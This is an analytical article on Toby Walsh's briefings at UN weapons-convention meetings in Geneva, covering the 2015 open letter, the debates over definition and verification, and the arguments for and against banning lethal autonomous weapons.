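# Toby Walsh's talks at the UN weapons convention in Geneva on banning lethal autonomous weapons

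## The weapons convention, the 2015 letter and Walsh's place at the Geneva meetings

Toby Walsh is a professor of artificial intelligence (AI) at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. He was listed on the programme of briefings at the United Nations in Geneva in April 2016, December 2016 and November 2017. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, ran the briefings alongside official meetings where governments were discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The governments were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Walsh wanted states to ban lethal autonomous weapons before anyone built them.

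### How the convention makes a rule

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. The UN's treaty register lists 128 parties (*Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*). The treaty is meant to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

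The main treaty sets out how states join and how they can add to it, and the prohibitions are in separate protocols. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The laser protocol matters most to anyone who wants autonomous weapons banned, because states agreed to it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers.

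Under Article 8 of the treaty, as printed in the ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2004), any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General circulates the proposal and convenes a conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, and at least eighteen, agree. Review Conferences, which meet about every five years, can also take up a proposal. Either kind of conference may adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have accepted it and binds only the states that accept it.

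The veto comes from the phrase "same manner". Governments adopted the convention by consensus, so a protocol needs consensus too, which in practice means that no party objects. Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, in a guest post for Disarmament Insight (2011), pointed out that the word "consensus" appears in neither Article 8 nor the rules of procedure. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers back to Article 8. Caughley wrote that some governments opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 and accepted adoption by consensus only that once, because they disagreed little about the text.

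The parties have since settled by practice what the wording left open. The president of the Second Review Conference stated in its *Final Document* (United Nations, 2001) that the parties had always proceeded by consensus and that "no decisions have been taken by vote". The parties apply this practice to agendas, mandates and reports as well as to protocols. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, in *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), recommended majority voting instead. But only the conference can decide to amend its rules, so under the present practice a single objector could presumably block that reform too.

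The consensus rule gives an unwilling state more protection than it needs, because the state can block a protocol for everyone else in the CCW when it could simply decline to join. In *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021), Human Rights Watch blamed the rule for letting a few countries halt progress on incendiary and autonomous weapons at that year's Review Conference. Treaty negotiations did not begin at the next one, in November 2026, either. Løvold recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report.

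Caughley did not favour the strict form of the consensus rule, but thought that consensus "properly applied" pushes states towards a compromise with the widest support. A treaty without the main military powers would also leave the states most likely to build autonomous weapons free to do so. Supporters of a ban can answer that states have negotiated treaties outside the CCW before. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2016), the Campaign's account of the April 2016 meeting, traces the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions to earlier failures in the CCW, after which Canada and then Norway started separate negotiations.

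### Autonomous weapons and human control

States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017, had a provisional description by December 2025. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and adds that nothing in the text is final until the group has agreed on all of it.

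Advocates of a ban usually start with what a person must still do, and their standard is meaningful human control. In the Campaign's version, as Wareham describes it, people must keep such control over the selection of targets and over every individual attack. The United States prefers the looser phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Two weapons illustrate the difficulty. The first is the Royal Air Force's Brimstone, a "fire-and-forget" missile, which needs no guidance from the crew after launch. Suppose a pilot identifies a column of tanks, judges that no civilians are close by, and fires. On a very literal reading, the missile then attacks without further human intervention. But a person chose the target, and the missile arrives so soon that what the pilot knew when firing is very probably still true.

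Suppose an operator launches an armed drone over a district with instructions to attack any vehicle matching a certain profile, and leaves it to search for six hours. The operator cannot say which vehicle the drone will hit, on which street, or who will be beside it. By the fifth hour, a bus may have pulled up next to the target. The operator has approved a description of a target, and software determines what fits it and when to strike.

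Walsh drew the line between these cases in *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, his evidence to a House of Lords inquiry in April 2023. He expected an international consensus to permit weapons like the Brimstone and to rule out more sophisticated autonomy, especially where a weapon operates by itself for "minutes, hours or days". Time here stands in for how much the situation can change after a human assesses it. It is a rough measure, and a missile that circles for two minutes before selecting a target falls somewhere in the middle. Walsh thought most weapons would fall clearly on one side or the other, but whether a ban can rest on such an informal line was already in dispute in April 2016.

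### The open letter of July 2015

Walsh came to the Geneva meetings mainly as one of the people behind a 2015 open letter on AI weapons, though he had also organised debates on the subject at two leading AI conferences in 2013 and 2014. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that he and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, announced the letter at a press conference in Buenos Aires during the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted the letter and checked signatures. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers Warn Against Autonomous Weapons Arms Race* (2015). Walsh helped to draft the text and handled much of the publicity.

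The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is four paragraphs long. It begins by defining autonomous weapons through examples, which include an armed quadcopter that hunts for people who meet set criteria but exclude cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. The signatories believed autonomous weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". The letter gives one argument for them, that replacing soldiers with machines spares the owner's troops, and one against, that it makes it easier to go to war.

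The letter then turns to what it calls the key question, an arms race. It says that if any major military power presses ahead, a global race is "virtually inevitable" and autonomous weapons will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need rare and expensive materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. In time they would reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter says they would be ideal for tasks such as assassination and killing a chosen ethnic group. It adds that most AI researchers, like most chemists and biologists, do not want to build weapons, and that they fear a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI. It also notes that scientists in other fields supported treaties against chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons. It ends by calling for "a ban on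 offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

The argument depends heavily on the claim that one power's decision would set off a race, but the letter gives little support for it. Cheap materials explain why the weapons would spread once they existed, but not why rivals would have to match the first builder, which needs a further claim about military advantage. The proposed ban is also narrower than it looks at first, because the word "offensive" exempts defensive systems, and the letter has no test for telling the two apart. The Campaign wanted a ban on the development, production and use of every weapon that selects and fires on targets without meaningful human control. At its events, Walsh was therefore supporting a broader ban than the one in the letter his fellow scientists had signed.

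The letter was also mismatched with the forum. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that it was meant to "help move the UN talks along", yet it mentions neither the UN nor the CCW. It is mainly about the danger of proliferation, while the CCW exists to limit suffering in war. Walsh acknowledged this difference in his 2023 evidence, writing that proliferation, terrorism and global insecurity go beyond the concerns of humanitarian law.

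The day after the launch, Tegmark counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the signatories. By 15 January 2016, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported 3,037 researchers, about 15 per cent of the total, and more than 17,000 others. The overall count later passed 34,000. Press coverage focused on Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the signatures of people such as Russell and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were stronger evidence that the field itself opposed these weapons.

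### Where and when Walsh spoke

The Campaign had been looking for such voices. Wareham (2017) explains in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems* that its member organisations launched it publicly in April 2013 to work for a pre-emptive ban. The Campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

The Campaign's first known UN invitation to Walsh was for New York. In October 2015 UNSW announced that he would speak that week at a side event of the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. This was a different body from the CCW, and because the announcement came out beforehand it establishes only the plan. The three Geneva events, all hosted by the Campaign in the Palais des Nations, were these:

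| Date | Title | On the programme with Walsh |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2016 | *A Normative Perspective* (on defining fully autonomous weapons by way of meaningful human control) | Bonnie Docherty, Human Rights Watch; Ian Kerr, University of Ottawa; Yukie Osa, Association for Aid and Relief, Japan (moderator) |
| 15 December 2016 | *The Way Forward: Why a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons Is Needed Now* | Jody Williams, Nobel Peace laureate; Mary Wareham; a World Council of Churches speaker, not yet named; Frank Sauer, International Committee for Robot Arms Control (moderator) |
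| 13 November 2017 | *Rationale for Banning Fully Autonomous Weapons* | Denise Garcia, International Committee for Robot Arms Control; Daan Kayser, PAX; Ara Marcen Naval, Amnesty International; Richard Moyes, Article 36; Mary Wareham (moderator) |

All three were side events, held as lunchtime briefings in a UN conference room and open to any interested delegates. Under the United Nations rules of 2006, which the parties used again in 2011, non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit papers, but they may speak in plenary only if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. UN staff interpret and record plenary statements. Side events have no such standing, and delegates need not reply to what they hear. Even observers' attendance can depend on consensus. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*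 that the CCW's annual meeting in November 2024 had to proceed informally because Russia would not confirm the rules without limits on observers.

Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany, who chaired the April 2016 meeting, invited 34 outside experts to address the plenary, and five of them belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Wareham's report names the five, and Walsh is not among them. It lists him in the Campaign's delegation, directly below Wareham's name. The report also says that the 14 April briefing on meaningful human control took place, but it doesn't name the speakers. Walsh very likely gave the talk, based on this report and the Campaign's invitation to all three of that week's briefings, *Transparency is Not Enough* (2016).

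The evidence for December is weaker. *The Way Forward* (2016), a flyer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, lists Walsh on a panel on 15 December, the day before the Fifth Review Conference was due to decide on the next stage of the talks. He probably appeared, but this is unconfirmed, since speakers sometimes drop out after a flyer is printed.

Of the three, November 2017 has the strongest evidence. In *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's account of that month's meetings, Wareham (2018) states that Walsh gave the introductory remarks on 13 November, the opening day of the GGE's first session. He drew attention to new open letters in which AI researchers in Australia and Canada asked their prime ministers to support a ban. Walsh had organised the Australian letter. Russell also attended and screened *Slaughterbots*, a short film from the Future of Life Institute.

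The Campaign continued to hold briefings in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2018) and *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018) describe two from April 2018, and neither lists Walsh as a speaker. In his 2023 evidence, Walsh wrote that he had spoken "half a dozen times" at UN meetings on the subject. New York and the three Geneva dates would account for four of those, if all went ahead as billed. He gave no dates or places for the others, which may not have been in Geneva or related to the CCW.

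## April 2016: can a weapon be banned without a definition or inspections?

The first Geneva briefing with Walsh on the programme was scheduled for 13:00 on Thursday 14 April 2016, in Conference Room XXIV of the Palais des Nations. In its flyer, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots advertised a discussion of "legal, ethical, and technical approaches to defining fully autonomous weapons". Docherty and Kerr both taught law, so Walsh presumably covered the technical part. According to Wareham, the meeting's chair used the same lunch break for informal consultations on the recommendations that states would adopt the next day. The diplomats most involved in the drafting probably attended those instead.

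Wareham's report doesn't describe what the speakers said. The best guide to Walsh's thinking is his *Taking a stand against 'killer robots'* (2016), an article for Australian readers that came out the same day and mentioned the upcoming talk. In it he responded to the objections that nobody could define the weapons to be banned and that nobody could check whether a state had given them up.

### Whether the definition comes first

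The official meeting had spent the whole of Tuesday on definitions. The United Kingdom argued that it was "too soon to ban something we cannot define", yet in the same session it offered a definition that covered only systems able to understand a commander's higher intent and choose suitable actions without human oversight. It added that existing highly automated weapons should not be part of the discussion. A state could accept a ban on those terms and still field a drone that searches a district for six hours and matches vehicles to a profile, because the drone could not understand its commander's intent.

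Read charitably, "we" meant all the states together, and they did disagree. Sayler reported in *More of the Same* that most delegations leaned towards either the British definition or a broader one covering any system that selects and engages targets without a human's specific authorisation. China, India and Russia declined to offer a definition, and India called the others' attempts "self-serving". The British government held its position into 2017. In a statement included in Article 36's *UK government*, it again used a definition to conclude that the weapons did not exist, then said it was very difficult to prohibit "something we are unable to define".

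Supporters of a ban replied that the British had the order backwards. Gro Nystuen, of the International Law and Policy Institute in Oslo, told the meeting that treaties do not define every weapon exhaustively and that negotiators usually settle definitions at the end. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on way forward, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2015) had also said that states decide what to include and what to leave out only in the last stage.

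The treaty on cluster munitions is good evidence for Nystuen's view. In February 2007, governments in Oslo committed themselves to prohibiting cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", which is about as vague as "meaningful human control". They settled the technical definition in the final days of the talks in Dublin in May 2008. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. The ability to find a target without help therefore counted in a weapon's favour, which was awkward for the campaigners of 2016.

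Brazil doubted that such precedents applied. According to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (2016), an essay by a participant in the meeting, Brazil pointed out that states had decades of experience with the earlier weapons and knew exactly what they did, while nobody had yet seen an autonomous weapon. Blinding lasers are an exception, since no army had used them either. But doctors already knew what a laser does to a retina, so the drafters at least agreed on the injury they wanted to prevent.

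Delegates eventually accepted that a final definition was not yet possible and that a provisional one would help. By September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, the chair, Ambassador Biontino, was reporting that proposals for a ban and for a moratorium all required a working definition. This modest demand is compatible with Nystuen's argument, which shows that talks can begin without a definition but doesn't establish Walsh's stronger claim.

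### What the laser and nuclear treaties define

Walsh thought a ban need not set a precise limit on autonomy. He noted that the blinding-laser protocol sets no maximum wavelength or wattage. He wrote that a treaty on autonomous weapons could require "meaningful" human control and rely on an international consensus to emerge about what that means.

He was right that the protocol sets no wattage limit, but it does set a numerical threshold for the injury. It prohibits laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which Article 4 defines as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. The disability is serious enough if the victim's visual acuity, measured with both eyes, is below 20/200, meaning the victim sees less at 20 feet than a normal eye sees at 200.

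This is a better precedent for Walsh than his own version of it. It suggests that negotiators could base the limit on what happens to people, without grading machines by how autonomous they are. For autonomous weapons, this would be a standard for the operator's role. The CNAS *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), from a Washington think tank that was wary of a pre-emptive ban, recommended much the same focus. It argued that humans' legal duties stay the same as technology changes, so people must have enough information about the weapon, the target and the context, and enough time, to decide whether an attack is lawful.

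Richard Moyes of Article 36, the organisation that coined "meaningful human control", had gone furthest towards spelling it out. Acheson (2016), in *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, lists the elements he presented on Tuesday:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene
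- accountability to a certain standard

None of these has a threshold. An eye specialist can measure 20/200 vision, but no comparable test shows whether an operator who had eight seconds to look at a grainy image exercised timely judgement. Article 36 conceded in its paper for the session, which Acheson quotes, that the elements do not immediately settle how much control is enough. Moyes (2016) also acknowledged in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that different actors were using the phrase in different ways. Walsh was confident in 2016 that a shared meaning would "undoubtably emerge", but seven years later he suspected that the term was too difficult to define.

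That admission comes from his 2023 evidence to the House of Lords, where Walsh called the search for a definition "a distraction". He offered a new analogy: no UN treaty on the proliferation or prohibition of nuclear weapons ever defines them, and this is an advantage, because the treaties will also cover designs that nobody has invented yet. An informal understanding of autonomous weapons would form in the same way. (He had begun the same section with a one-line definition of his own, as weapons that "identify, track and target without human oversight".)

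The analogy holds for the two best-known treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, some delegations made the same observation about the Non-Proliferation Treaty at a later session of the expert group. The analogy fails for the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Article 5 of the *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can release nuclear energy "in an uncontrolled manner" and has characteristics appropriate for warlike use. Walsh might answer that Latin American governments negotiated that treaty among themselves, outside the UN, but Article 5 is broad enough to cover future designs, so a definition need not become obsolete as he feared.

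Nuclear weapons are also unusually easy to leave undefined, because they all depend on a chain reaction in a few rare materials and governments agree on which bombs are nuclear. Governments disagree about which missiles are autonomous, and the British and the broader definitions of April 2016 would classify many weapons differently. A treaty that didn't define autonomy would let each party use whichever definition suited it.

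### Bans without inspectors

Australia had raised the other objection. Walsh quoted an official Australian statement that any agreed limits on autonomy would also require ways of "verifying compliance", and that states should not underestimate how complex this would be. He called the statement "not just unhelpful but also wrong", since "almost no weapon banned by the UN has a compliance regime". Nobody inspects for blinding lasers or anti-personnel mines, he wrote, and the biological weapons convention relies on states' own reports and on Security Council investigations that have never taken place. (Russia requested one in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council declined.)

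The treaties vary more than that:

| Treaty | What counts as the weapon | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | A device that can release nuclear energy uncontrollably and suits warlike use | International inspectors of nuclear material, and a regional agency |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No definition | International inspectors of nuclear material, in states without nuclear weapons |
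| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germs and toxins of types or in amounts with no peaceful justification | No inspectors; a party may complain to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Toxic chemicals, except for permitted purposes | A permanent inspectorate in The Hague |
| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | The protocol provides for nobody |
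| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Mines that a person's presence, proximity or contact sets off | Annual reports by states, and fact-finding missions if the parties approve one |

Walsh is right that states often agree to bans without inspectors. This answers Australia's suggestion that verification has to be worked out first, but it doesn't show that such bans hold. The biological convention is the hardest case for his argument. The Soviet Union, one of its three founding sponsors, ran a secret weapons programme for two decades afterwards that employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Walsh accepted that bans "have not been 100% effective", but here the violator was a superpower whose rivals had given up the same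 weapons.

The chemical weapons ban is a problem for Walsh's argument because it relies on inspections. In his 2023 evidence, he held up the 1993 convention as a model of new law that went further than the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Much of what it added was a duty to declare stockpiles and destroy them under the kind of inspection he had called unnecessary in 2016. In July 2023 the inspectorate confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, in the United States. Inspection did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, but investigators established that its air force was responsible. The biological weapons convention has no body that could do the same.

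Cheating also matters more with some weapons than with others. A hidden store of blinding lasers would be unlikely to decide a war, so states could give up these lasers without much trust in each other. If autonomous weapons bring the advantages that make people fear an arms race, governments will want far better assurance that their rivals have given them up too.

### A drone with a removable operator

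Finally, Walsh argued that a ban would not impede civilian technology. Surgeons use lasers to repair eyes even though no army uses them to blind people. Similarly, he argued, a ban on autonomous weapons would not delay driverless cars, which he expected to reduce Australia's roughly one thousand road deaths a year. This narrow point seems right, because the treaty would prohibit a way of using force, and engineers could still develop machine vision and navigation.

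An eye surgeon's laser is a poor starting point for a battlefield weapon, but Walsh himself wrote that "much the same" technology would go into an autonomous car as into an autonomous drone. A ban that spared the car industry would have to leave that technology legal, which would make compliance hard to check.

A drone might be programmed to fly along a road, pick out a vehicle with image-recognition software and send the picture to an operator. It would fire only if the vehicle matched the target profile and the operator pressed a button to approve. An engineer could change the program to remove the need for approval, or to treat ten seconds without a reply as approval. An inspector who took the drone apart before and after the change would find the same airframe, camera, radio and warhead.

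Inspectors could find the change by reading the software, but they would see only the version installed on the day of the visit. The owner could load another that evening, and few armies would let a rival study the code that recognises that rival's tanks. A tamper-resistant log of every approval might help, but the owner would still hold it, and a record that somebody pressed a button doesn't show that they had the time or information to judge.

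The strike itself also gives little evidence of whether a weapon was autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* says that an autonomous version of the Reaper, a large American drone, would differ from the piloted one in its software, not its casing. The essay cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who thought a country might not even know whether its adversary had used an autonomous system or a remotely piloted one. If a drone kept hunting after the defenders had jammed its radio link, they would have good reason to suspect it was autonomous, but its owner could reply that a person had approved the target before the link failed.

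Walsh came close to identifying this difficulty but did not draw the conclusion. He warned in a 2016 article that terrorists and rogue nations would have "no qualms about removing any safeguards", and in his 2023 evidence he said autonomy "can be added to any weapon system". The case has also become more pressing since he first wrote. SafeGround's *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a campaign primer, refers to many reports that both sides in Ukraine are using loitering munitions with autonomous functions. Loitering munitions circle an area while their sensors look for targets.

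In its statement to the Fifth Review Conference in December 2016, Australia (2016) called a sweeping prohibition "premature" and gave a further reason for caution, warning that weapons which change their behaviour as they learn would be particularly hard to test, verify and review. It was referring to the legal reviews that states carry out on their own weapons, but if an army cannot be sure how its own system will behave, a foreign inspector is unlikely to do better. Australia shared Walsh's worry that the technology would spread to armed groups, but it proposed more research into the risk instead of the ban he wanted.

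### What stigma can do

Walsh's best reply is that a ban can work without catching every violation, by making a weapon disreputable and closing the market for it. "No arms company today will sell you one", he wrote of blinding lasers, and history supports him. In 1995 the Chinese manufacturer Norinco was advertising a portable laser weapon, the ZM-87, that could damage eyesight. In January of that year the United States opposed a protocol banning such weapons, arguing that it would hamper legitimate military lasers, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The conference adopted one nine months later. Goose, in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, recalled that military lawyers had also called bans on landmines and cluster munitions unnecessary and unachievable shortly before states agreed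 to them.

The adopted protocol still allowed lasers that attack optical equipment, so armies gave up little. They would give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons, but stigma could still discourage some use of the drone with the removable operator. A large army that wanted to use it without the operator's approval would have to write doctrine, train crews, run trials and sign contracts, which would leave documents and witnesses. A reputable manufacturer would hesitate to advertise an unsupervised mode. These pressures would probably keep such weapons out of many arsenals and make the ones that did appear less reliable.

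They would do much less about a buyer who orders the lawful version and removes the approval step at home, or about an armed group that builds its own from a commercial drone and free software. Stigma also depends on having someone to blame. A landmine in a field is evidence of a violation, but the wreckage from a strike looks the same whether or not anyone approved it. In his 2023 evidence, Walsh also said that autonomous weapons would make it harder to determine who had attacked, and he cited drone attacks on a Russian airbase in Syria for which responsibility was uncertain.

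The success of a ban therefore depends largely on whether the states able to build the weapons come to share the taboo. Fourteen governments supported a ban by the end of the April 2016 meeting, including five that had joined that week. Sayler judged that none of the fourteen would be able to produce such weapons on its own in the foreseeable future. States can also abandon a taboo after accepting it. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all worried about Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

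## December 2016 and November 2017: the arms race and the objections to a ban

The briefing on 15 December 2016 was meant to explain why states needed a ban "now". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign Delegation* (2016) lists Walsh as a delegate in Geneva from 14 to 16 December, which makes it more likely that he spoke there. The Campaign reported in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* that dozens of government delegates came to its two briefings that week. Neither document quotes him. But around that time he argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that an arms race would follow without a ban (*Why the United Nations Must Move Forward With a Killer Robots Ban*, as reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation). He reused much of the wording the following March in *Beware the Killer Robots* (2017).

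### The steps of the arms-race argument

Walsh had already set out this sequence of claims in an article he wrote in autumn 2015. Conn (2015), in *From CNN*, lists the five claims: the weapons are near, there will be an arms race, and the weapons will proliferate, kill many civilians and be hard to regulate.

On this view, the weapons are near because they require little new technology. A Predator drone flies itself much of the time, but a soldier decides when to fire. In a later essay, *Killer robots*, Walsh called replacing that soldier with a computer "a small technical step". The computer need not be clever, and he wrote in 2018 that "stupid AI" worried him most.

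The next step in the argument is that once one major power builds such weapons, its rivals will follow. The 2015 letter asserted this without explaining it. Walsh later argued that rivals would follow because the weapons would let an army grow without finding more soldiers and take on missions too dangerous for people. In his 2023 evidence to the House of Lords, he added that swarms would overwhelm conventional forces and that "defence will only be possible with other autonomous systems". If that is true, even a government that would prefer a world without these weapons cannot safely let a rival build them first.

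Then, as the 2015 letter had warned, the weapons spread to terrorists and rogue states. Walsh argued that most conflicts are between unequal sides, so the robots would mostly fight humans, many of them civilians.

This last step depends less on the others than he implied. In 2023 he expected terrorists to use autonomous weapons before responsible armies thought them accurate enough, because a weapon that hits the wrong people half the time may be even more frightening. But such a group would not need an arms race between the great powers, and a treaty between states would not stop it. Walsh's best answer, which underlies the letter's comparison with the Kalashnikov, is that amateurs can build a few weapons, while an arms industry can build millions of cheap and reliable ones. This argument is persuasive about the scale of the danger but less persuasive about the risk of a single attack.

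He was also unclear about whether the race had started. In the 2017 article he warned of a race if there was no ban, then added that one was "already underway, although it is largely undeclared". His evidence was an American weapons programme worth US$18 billion. That spending shows that one country had started, but he gave no figures for any other. If the race had begun, a ban would be harder to get, because governments would be giving up something they had already paid for.

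### The founders' letter and the November talk

States had agreed to hold the GGE's first session in 2017, but the convention's president cancelled the August dates because some countries had not paid their contributions. Walsh used the gap to release a new open letter at the opening of that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Melbourne, when the talks should have been starting.

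The signatories were 116 founders of AI and robotics companies from 26 countries, including Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of Element AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a press release from Walsh's university, companies in the field had never taken a joint position. Before that, only Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm, had formally called for a ban.

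The press release presented the letter as a call for a ban, but Morris (2017) noted in Fortune that the letter itself was more cautious. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders asked the UN "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers" and offered their engineers' advice. Because the founders owned a good part of the civilian industry, their signatures helped to answer the worry that a ban would hurt it. The signatures were weaker evidence of what arms manufacturers would accept.

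The GGE finally met on 13 November. The Journal, an Irish news site, quoted Walsh as telling a side event that week that "these will be weapons of mass destruction". The Campaign held only one briefing during the session, so he almost certainly said this in his introductory remarks on the opening day. The site also quoted him as saying that the arms race "is happening today", without specifying where. He was "quite confident" that states would ban the weapons, and his only concern was whether they would do it now or "wait for people to die first".

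Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the session, responded to complaints about the slow pace by telling reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warning against dramatising the issue. Gill's remark did not address Walsh's fear of what people would do with obedient machines.

### One programmer in place of an army

Walsh called autonomous weapons a means of mass destruction because one person could launch so many of them. A single small armed drone might kill one person or a carload, far fewer than a nuclear bomb. Anyone who wanted to do harm on a large scale used to have to persuade, train, feed and pay an army. "Now just one programmer could control hundreds of weapons," he wrote in *Killer robots*. The limit would be the number of machines, whereas a hundred remotely piloted drones in the air also need something like a hundred pilots.

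The strongest part of this argument is that soldiers have to be persuaded. They can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, desert, or tell a journalist. A dictator with autonomous weapons would need the consent of far fewer people. Nine members of the US Congress seem to have been thinking of a similar change when they urged their government to support a ban at the December 2016 conference. They wrote that lethal robots would be "a new method of warfare" and not simply another weapon.

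The comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. Somebody has to buy, charge, arm, transport and launch several hundred drones, and the defenders will shoot some of them down. If each remaining drone kills one or two people, the result is a massacre, but far short of the destruction of a city. Killing on a nuclear scale would take tens of thousands of drones, with factories to build them and depots to store them. A large state could manage that, but Walsh's claim in Gulf News' *It’s not too late to save the world from killer robots* that a powerful army would take only "a couple of 3-D printers and a modest bank balance" is much less plausible.

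### The boycott of KAIST

That article appeared in April 2018, just after Walsh had tried more direct pressure. In February, KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, had opened a centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. The Korea Times reported that KAIST was joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms, and Korean media mentioned unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters.

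More than fifty researchers from 30 countries signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), which Walsh organised. They promised not to visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until Shin gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Shin gave it within days, and the researchers had called off the boycott by 9 April, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reported. Walsh described it as "an overnight success".

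The KAIST boycott was a modest success. KAIST denied that it had ever intended to build lethal autonomous weapons, so the boycott may have won a promise about plans that did not exist. The researchers had not asked KAIST to close the centre or drop Hanwha, and they arranged no way of checking that it kept its promise. The threat worked because a university, unlike an arms company, needs foreign colleagues.

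Hanwha's history is a problem for Walsh's argument that once the world found autonomous weapons unacceptable, arms companies would make something else and stay off "some UN blacklist". Norway's state pension fund had excluded Hanwha from its investments years earlier over cluster munitions, but the boycott letter described the company as still involved in producing them. South Korea had not joined the treaty that bans them.

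### Would machines spare more civilians?

The most serious objection to a ban is that autonomous weapons might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do. At the November 2017 session, the United States argued that autonomy could improve the guidance of missiles and bombs, "reducing the likelihood of inadvertently striking civilians", according to an Associated Press report quoted in Common Dreams' *'These Will Be Weapons of Mass Destruction'*. Wareham reports that Egypt and Sierra Leone questioned a similar claim by one of the invited experts. She says Israel also opposed a ban, because it thought the weapons' "futuristic nature" called for a careful, incremental approach. Outside the UN, the technology writer Evan Ackerman asked whether armed robots could cause fewer casualties on both sides than armed humans, according to Gizmodo.

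Walsh had answered this before the Geneva talks. In *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015), he cited leaked documents suggesting that nearly nine in ten people killed by American drone strikes were not the intended target. A human made the final decision in those strikes, he wrote, and the figures "will be much worse when we replace that human with a computer". This is a poor argument, because bad results from human operators are a reason to want something better and are not evidence about machines. His other points were sounder for 2015. He argued that robots could not yet tell a combatant from a civilian or judge whether an attack was proportionate, and that anyone might hack them.

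The World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016) gave a better reply to the precision argument, which assumes that armies would use robots in the same places and numbers as soldiers. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack will still kill more civilians if an army attacks with it five times as often.

By 2023 Walsh had largely stopped disputing the accuracy of machines. He told the House of Lords that autonomous systems can reduce collateral damage "by targeting more accurately than humans can", but that this benefit doesn't require full autonomy. A human operator could choose the target and fire, and the weapon could act on its own only to call off the attack if it detected that the target was not legitimate.

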